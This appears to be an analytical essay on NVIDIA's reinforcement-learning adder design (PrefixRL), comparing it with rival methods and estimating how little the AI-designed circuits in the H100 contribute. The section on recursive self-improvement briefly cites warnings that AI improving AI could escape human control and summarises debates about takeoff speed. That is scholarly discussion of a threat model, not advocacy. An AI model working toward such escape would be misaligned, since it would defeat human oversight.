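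The small budget is an unfair test of what PrefixRL can eventually find, but a reasonable test of practical use, because PrefixRL has to train again for every new width, timing pattern and delay target. PrefixAgent needs only one round of fine-tuning, which takes about 12 hours on eight H100 GPUs, and then designs each adder more than ten times faster than the search methods. Zuo and colleagues overstate PrefixRL's running time when they put a full 64-bit run at several weeks. NVIDIA reported about five days, and estimated 44 days for a version without parallel processing.

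Much of PrefixAgent's advantage comes from adder theory. It first designs only the "backbone", the nodes that compute the final carry, and a fixed procedure fills in the rest. When all bits arrive together, this can produce graphs that meet Snir's lower bound on nodes plus depth. For 16 bits, designing only the backbone cuts the number of possibilities from about 10⁴⁸ to 10⁶. The language model then adds or copies nodes where the tools report that the circuit is too slow. Its training examples come from a program that lists equivalent ways of grouping the columns and records the steps between them. Without that training, the same model with the same tools produced a 64-bit adder of 1,106 square micrometres for the first timing pattern, slightly worse than PrefixRL's. PrefixAgent, which beats PrefixRL by the widest margin in this test, uses some of the human design rules that PrefixRL avoided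 on principle.

Zuo and colleagues also compared PrefixAgent with a commercial tool in a 32-nanometre process. Its adders were 3 to 6% smaller than the tool's at nearly the same delay. That is much less than NVIDIA's 25%, even though PrefixAgent beat PrefixRL in the other test. The results do not contradict each other, because the tools, processes and timing all differ, but they are a reason not to treat 25% as a typical margin. The gain was smaller still in an array of 256 multiply-and-add units, like those in AI accelerators, where PrefixAgent's adders reduced the total area by about 2% with the commercial tools.

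### Reinforcement learning against other kinds of search

PrefixRL's modest showing at small budgets could simply mean that it needs more samples. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Circuits Optimization via Model-Based Circuit Genetic Evolution*, argue that the problem is deeper, and that the reward itself points the agent towards the wrong goal. If f(s) is the cost of circuit s and γ the discount factor, an agent that earns the improvement at each step collects a total of

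f(s₀) − (1 − γ) [f(s₁) + γ f(s₂) + γ² f(s₃) + …]

To maximise this, the agent has to keep a low weighted average cost across all the circuits it visits, whereas a designer cares only about the best one.

Suppose two agents start from a circuit with a score of 5.0, where lower is better. One moves to a circuit that scores 4.8 and stays there. The other passes through two circuits that score 5.3 and ends at one that scores 4.6. The second agent finds the better adder, but with PrefixRL's discount factor of 0.75, its total discounted reward is only 0.09, compared with 0.20 for the first. With a factor of 0.99, the second agent's total would be 0.39, higher than the first's.

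Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy under such a reward ends at a local optimum, a circuit that no single move can improve. The proof assumes that the agent can choose to stop, which PrefixRL's agent cannot do. It also doesn't show that the local optimum is a bad one, since the best possible circuit is a local optimum too. They argue that it often is bad, because synthesis results vary erratically after even minor changes to a circuit, which creates many local optima. This is plausible, but the problem is less serious in practice than in the theorem, because a designer can keep the best circuit found at any point in training, not just the final one.

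Their experiments are more relevant to the practical question. They compared their genetic method, MUTE, with NVIDIA's 2022 version of PrefixRL with restarts, not the original, and kept training times comparable. On 64-bit adders, MUTE beat that version by 14% in hypervolume, which measures how much of the area-delay plane a frontier dominates. Hypervolume depends on an arbitrary reference point, so the 14% can't be converted into a saving in area or delay. Against HAVE, a newer reinforcement learning method from the same group, MUTE's lead was only 3% at 16 and 64 bits and 11% at 32.

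MUTE also relies partly on reinforcement learning, since a Q-network supplies its first population and proposes many of its mutations. The group tested these parts separately on multipliers. At 16 bits, a genetic search without the Q-network scored 594, compared with 506 for HAVE, and took about half the time. Adding the Q-network raised the score to 608. Simulated annealing scored only 450, so search methods that use synthesis feedback do not all perform equally well.

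The evidence that feedback from real circuits matters is therefore much better than the evidence that reinforcement learning does. Changing the feedback reversed the ranking of PrefixRL's own adders, while replacing reinforcement learning with a genetic algorithm improved the results with a modest number of synthesis runs. Reinforcement learning remains useful as a component, as in MUTE and PrefixGPT, and it may still be the better choice when half a million synthesis runs are feasible. Neither Song's group nor Zuo's tested PrefixRL with anywhere near that many runs.

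## AI-designed circuits in the H100 and the claim that AI speeds up AI hardware

A better adder improves a GPU only to the extent that the GPU depends on its adders, and NVIDIA has published very little that would show how much it does. Its claim about the H100, the main GPU of the Hopper generation, is one sentence in the July 2022 blog post, where NVIDIA wrote that Hopper "has nearly 13,000 instances of AI-designed circuits".

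### What the 13,000 figure counts

An instance is one physical copy of a circuit, and a GPU consists largely of repeated blocks. *NVIDIA Hopper Architecture In-Depth* (NVIDIA, 2022) lists 144 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do most of the computing, for the full chip. If each contained 90 AI-designed circuits, the total would be 12,960, which fits "nearly 13,000", and those 90 could be copies of just a few designs. This is a guess, because NVIDIA has not said how many distinct designs there are or where on the chip they are.

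NVIDIA also has not said what share of the chip's adders AI designed, but it can't be all of them. The full chip has 18,432 cores for 32-bit arithmetic, each of which needs at least one adder, and its matrix-multiplication units contain many more. The blog post does not specify which kinds of prefix circuit AI designed for Hopper or give a figure for the effect on the whole chip's speed or power use.

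TweakTown's headline, *NVIDIA H100 GPU has nearly 13,000 AI-designed arithmetic circuits*, added "arithmetic", a reasonable reading of the blog post, and dropped "instances", so readers could easily imagine 13,000 separate designs. NVIDIA does not appear to have published a count for Blackwell, Hopper's successor, or for any later GPU.

### A rough estimate of the area

The blog post does contain enough for a rough estimate, though NVIDIA did not make one. It shows a 64-bit PrefixRL adder with an area of 31.4 square micrometres. If all the AI-designed circuits in Hopper were copies of that adder, their total area would be

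13,000 × 31.4 µm² ≈ 408,000 µm² ≈ 0.41 mm²

The chip measures 814 square millimetres, according to NVIDIA, so the circuits would fill about 0.05% of it. If each were 25% smaller than a commercial tool's version, as in NVIDIA's best case, the tool's versions would have filled 0.54 square millimetres. The saving would be about 0.14 square millimetres, or one six-thousandth of the chip.

This estimate is rough because the real circuits may be larger or smaller than this adder, and NVIDIA does not name the manufacturing process behind the 31.4 figure. But for a 25% saving to free even 1% of the chip, the average AI-designed circuit would have to occupy about 1,900 square micrometres, or 60 times the area of the 64-bit adder.

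A circuit's area does not measure its effect on the chip's speed, though. A chip's clock can run only as fast as the slowest path between two registers, the elements that hold values from one clock tick to the next, so one small circuit on that path can limit the speed of the entire chip. Suppose the slowest path takes 0.50 nanoseconds, of which an adder takes 0.20 (made-up figures). An adder that is 10% faster shortens the path to 0.48 nanoseconds, and the clock can rise by 4%, from 2.00 to 2.08 gigahertz, even though the adder takes up almost none of the chip's area.

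The gain would be that large only if no other path were nearly as slow. If the next slowest path takes 0.495 nanoseconds, the clock speed can rise by only 1%. Paths often have similar delays because design tools shrink the gates on any path with time to spare. Dally describes the goal as a small adder that is only just fast enough, which suggests that NVIDIA mainly uses PrefixRL to save area and power at a clock speed it has already chosen. If so, the area estimate is a fair guide to the benefit.

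### The AI Index

The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, brought the case to a wider audience. Its chapter on technical performance mentions the NVIDIA circuits three times. A highlight headed "AI starts to build better AI" pairs them with Google's use of its language model PaLM to improve PaLM itself, and ends with the forecast that "Self-improving AI learning will accelerate AI progress." A timeline of 2022 lists them under 8 July, the date of NVIDIA's blog post, with the heading "Nvidia Uses Reinforcement Learning to Design Better-Performing GPUs". A section on AI for science gives the number of instances as "over 13,000", although NVIDIA had written "nearly 13,000".

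The error in the number is trivial. The timeline heading is a bigger problem because NVIDIA had measured better adders but had published no measurement of a better GPU. The forecast goes even further beyond the evidence. Stanford HAI does not estimate how much either example had accelerated anything, and the two have little in common except that AI improved something that AI uses.

The same chapter includes a figure that could have served as a baseline. The median GPU of 2022 delivered 1.4 times as much computing per dollar as the median GPU of 2021 and 5,600 times as much as that of 2003. The growth since 2003 amounts to a doubling about every 1.5 years, and nearly all of it came before Hopper. Evidence that AI-designed circuits accelerate AI hardware would have to include growth above this trend, and a 1.4-fold gain in a year is slightly below it.

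The full report's ten main takeaways do not mention the case. One of them, on AI as a scientist, cites nuclear fusion, matrix multiplication and antibodies, the other three items in the AI-for-science section. Stanford HAI did repeat the "better AI" highlight, including its forecast, in its list of highlights by chapter.

### Has recursive self-improvement begun?

Thomas Woodside used the NVIDIA case in a more careful argument. "Recursive self-improvement is already here," Woodside (2022) wrote in *Examples of AI Increasing AI Progress*. Recursive self-improvement is the idea that AI could improve AI, which could then improve AI further. Woodside thought people who talked about preparing for the day it "kicks in" were overlooking what already existed. The examples included game-playing programs that train against themselves, neural networks that design other networks, coding assistants, and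 Google's use of reinforcement learning on its AI chips. In the NVIDIA example, neural networks running on GPUs help design more efficient GPUs, which can run more neural networks. Woodside later compiled a similar list for the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

Woodside did not claim that any of this was explosive. All the examples needed people, who are slow, and this prevented a sudden takeoff for the time being. Woodside concedes that the examples may feel underwhelming, but adds that the start of an exponential often does. By October 2023, *Examples of AI Improving AI*, the list Woodside (2023) kept for the Center for AI Safety, had grown to 39 entries. Its introduction mentions GPU circuits "that were once designed by humans" and cites warnings that recursive self-improvement at a larger scale could take AI beyond human control. The ten most recent entries are all about software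 or training data, not chips.

Readers of the 2022 post disagreed about what such examples imply for the speed of takeoff. One wrote that the examples fit a gradual takeoff, in which AI contributes a little to AI research at first, then 60% of the improvements, then 90%, and eventually all of them. Another, who was about evenly split between the gradual and sudden views, replied that the examples had not surprised people who expect a sudden takeoff.

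A third commenter used Bayes' rule to argue that the evidence favored the gradual view. Under the sudden view, there could have been either an explosion by now or the modest progress that people had seen. Under the gradual view, only modest progress was expected, so the real outcome was more probable. As a reply pointed out, this argument fails if nobody on the sudden side expected such minor gains to set off an explosion by 2022. A better version later in the thread was that a sudden takeoff implies fewer AI-driven productivity gains beforehand, so each one counts slightly against it. Another commenter objected that the two sides disagree about how sharply progress will bend upwards, not about how high it will be before the bend. This commenter had spent about an hour with Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, two researchers who expect a more gradual takeoff, looking for five-year predictions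 on which they differed, and had found it hard.

Even the better version gives the NVIDIA case little weight. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the gradual view implied a 90% chance of seeing something like PrefixRL by 2022 and the sudden view implied 80%. Someone who started at 50% on the gradual view should then move to 53%.

A shorter comment in the thread is more useful because it offers something to measure. The commenter proposed calling the existing kind of self-improvement "subcritical", meaning that AI helps to improve AI, but each unit of effort yields less than one unit in return. By this standard, PrefixRL is far below the threshold. If one six-thousandth more usable chip area meant one six-thousandth more computing, Hopper's improved circuits would save about five of the 32,000 GPU hours in NVIDIA's higher figure for training on 64-bit adders. Circuit synthesis, the slow part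 of that training, ran on CPUs, which a better GPU does not speed up.

The loop could be stronger elsewhere in chip design. In his slides for the 2023 DARPA talk, Dally drew GPUs, deep learning and EDA tools as a triangle in which each helps another. He credited GPUs with speeding up some EDA work, such as logic simulation and placement, by more than 1,000 times. That speedup is much larger than any effect PrefixRL has had on GPUs, but it comes mostly from running conventional design software on faster hardware.

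### Where GPU performance has come from

Dally has also explained in detail why GPUs improved so much. In a *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* talk at the National University of Singapore, Dally (2026) put the gain in performance per GPU at 5,000 times over the twelve years from the Kepler generation of 2012 to Blackwell.

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats, from 32 bits down to 4 | 32 |
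| Complex instructions that do many operations at once | about 13 |
| Manufacturing process, from 28 to 4 nanometres | 3 |
| Sparsity (skipping multiplications by zero) | 2 |
| Two chips in one package, counted as one GPU | 2 |

Dally gave no figure for complex instructions in the talk; the 13 comes from dividing the 5,000 by the other four factors. Shorter formats help so much because the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so halving the length cuts the energy to a quarter. Complex instructions spread a fixed energy overhead over more work. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules, 20 times as much as the single multiply-and-add it might trigger. A matrix instruction performs 128 operations for the same 30 picojoules, which reduces the overhead to 22%.

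The table does not include AI-designed circuits, although Dally knew about them. The 2023 slides also leave them out of a similar account of a 1,000-fold gain up to the H100, but present PrefixRL as a success a few slides later. NVIDIA's account of the H100 at launch omits them too. It attributes a roughly sixfold gain over the previous chip, the A100, to 22% more multiprocessors, faster multiprocessors (a factor of 2), an 8-bit number format (another factor of 2), and higher clock speeds (a factor of 1.3).

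The breakdowns rule out a large effect from the circuits, but not a small one. A smaller adder might help to fit in another multiprocessor, and a faster one might help to raise the clock speed, so the circuits' effect could be included in other entries. NVIDIA credits the extra multiprocessors and higher clock speed to the new manufacturing process, though, and Dally's factors are too coarse to show a gain of a few percent. For comparison, Dally said that six months of software tuning made the H100 two and a half to three times faster on standard AI benchmarks, with no change to the hardware.

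Better arithmetic circuits matter for energy use. In a research accelerator that Dally described in Singapore, arithmetic and the data paths around it used most of the power. But most of the energy of arithmetic goes into multiplication, and many AI workloads are limited by how fast data arrives. When a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, its speed depends mainly on how fast the GPU can read the model from memory, which a faster adder doesn't change. Dally said in March 2026 that a 4-bit multiply-and-add takes about 10 femtojoules, while fetching the data from external memory takes about 1,000 times as much, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026).

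On the same occasion, Dally said that PrefixRL's designs were "20 or 30% better than the human designs", but he did not say by what measure. The figure is consistent with the breakdown of GPU gains, because it applies to a very small part of a chip. PC Gamer quotes the remark in context, where Dally is talking about adders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* paraphrases it as a claim about "chip designs", which could easily lead readers to think that AI had made whole GPUs 20 or 30% better.

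### Which feedback loop the case belongs to

AI can feed back into its own progress in three ways. In a software loop, AI finds better algorithms or training methods, which developers can start using within days or weeks. In a chip-design loop, AI helps design better chips, but nobody benefits until a factory has made them and a data centre has installed them. In a chip-production loop, AI helps make more chips, for instance by running factories or improving manufacturing equipment.

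PrefixRL belongs to the chip-design loop. NVIDIA presented it as a way to get more out of a given manufacturing process now that Moore's law, the long-running trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors, is slowing down. It changes what goes on a chip but not how many chips a factory can make. Stanford HAI's highlight combined this loop with the software loop by including Google's work on PaLM, which involved no new hardware. Woodside's list also combines the two. Fast progress in one loop is little evidence of fast progress in the other. For example, the evaluator METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI, but this estimate is about AI research, not circuits.

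The chip-design loop can speed up if AI produces better designs or produces them in less time. NVIDIA has claimed only better designs for PrefixRL. The company's clearest saving in time comes from NVCell, a separate reinforcement learning program that redraws the 2,500 to 3,000 cells of its cell library for each new manufacturing process. That job used to take eight people about ten months, and NVCell does it overnight on one GPU. This saves less than seven of the 3,000 person-years that Dally says it takes to design a new GPU, or roughly 0.2%. According to Dally, the longest stage is verification, which means checking that a design does what it should. NVIDIA is trying to shorten that stage with AI too.

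Google has also used AI to design part of an arithmetic circuit. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Google's Gemini language models, had rewritten part of a matrix multiplication circuit and removed unneeded bits. After checks that the circuit still gave correct results, engineers put the change into an upcoming TPU, Google's AI chip. Unlike PrefixRL, AlphaEvolve edits the code in which engineers describe hardware, so in principle it can change any part of a chip. A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for TPU design, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

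Like NVIDIA, Google gave no figure for the effect on the whole chip. It did report that a software change by the same agent recovers an average of 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. That change had been running for over a year by May 2025. The percentage is about forty times the share of the H100's area that PrefixRL's circuits would free, according to the area estimate, and the change applied to machines Google already owned.

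AI's role in chip design has grown since then. Computer Weekly reported that Dally said in March 2026 he would love to tell an AI "Design me a new GPU" and go skiing for a couple of days, but that this was a long way off. In April, the start-up Verkoran described a system of AI agents that designed a complete processor from a 219-word specification, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. The processor was about as fast as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011, and the company tested it only in simulation. On 18 November, in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, OpenAI reported that its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models, and improved the designs of general-purpose processor cores. Because these general models can work on many parts of a chip, they could speed up the chip-design loop far more than a program that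 designs only prefix circuits.
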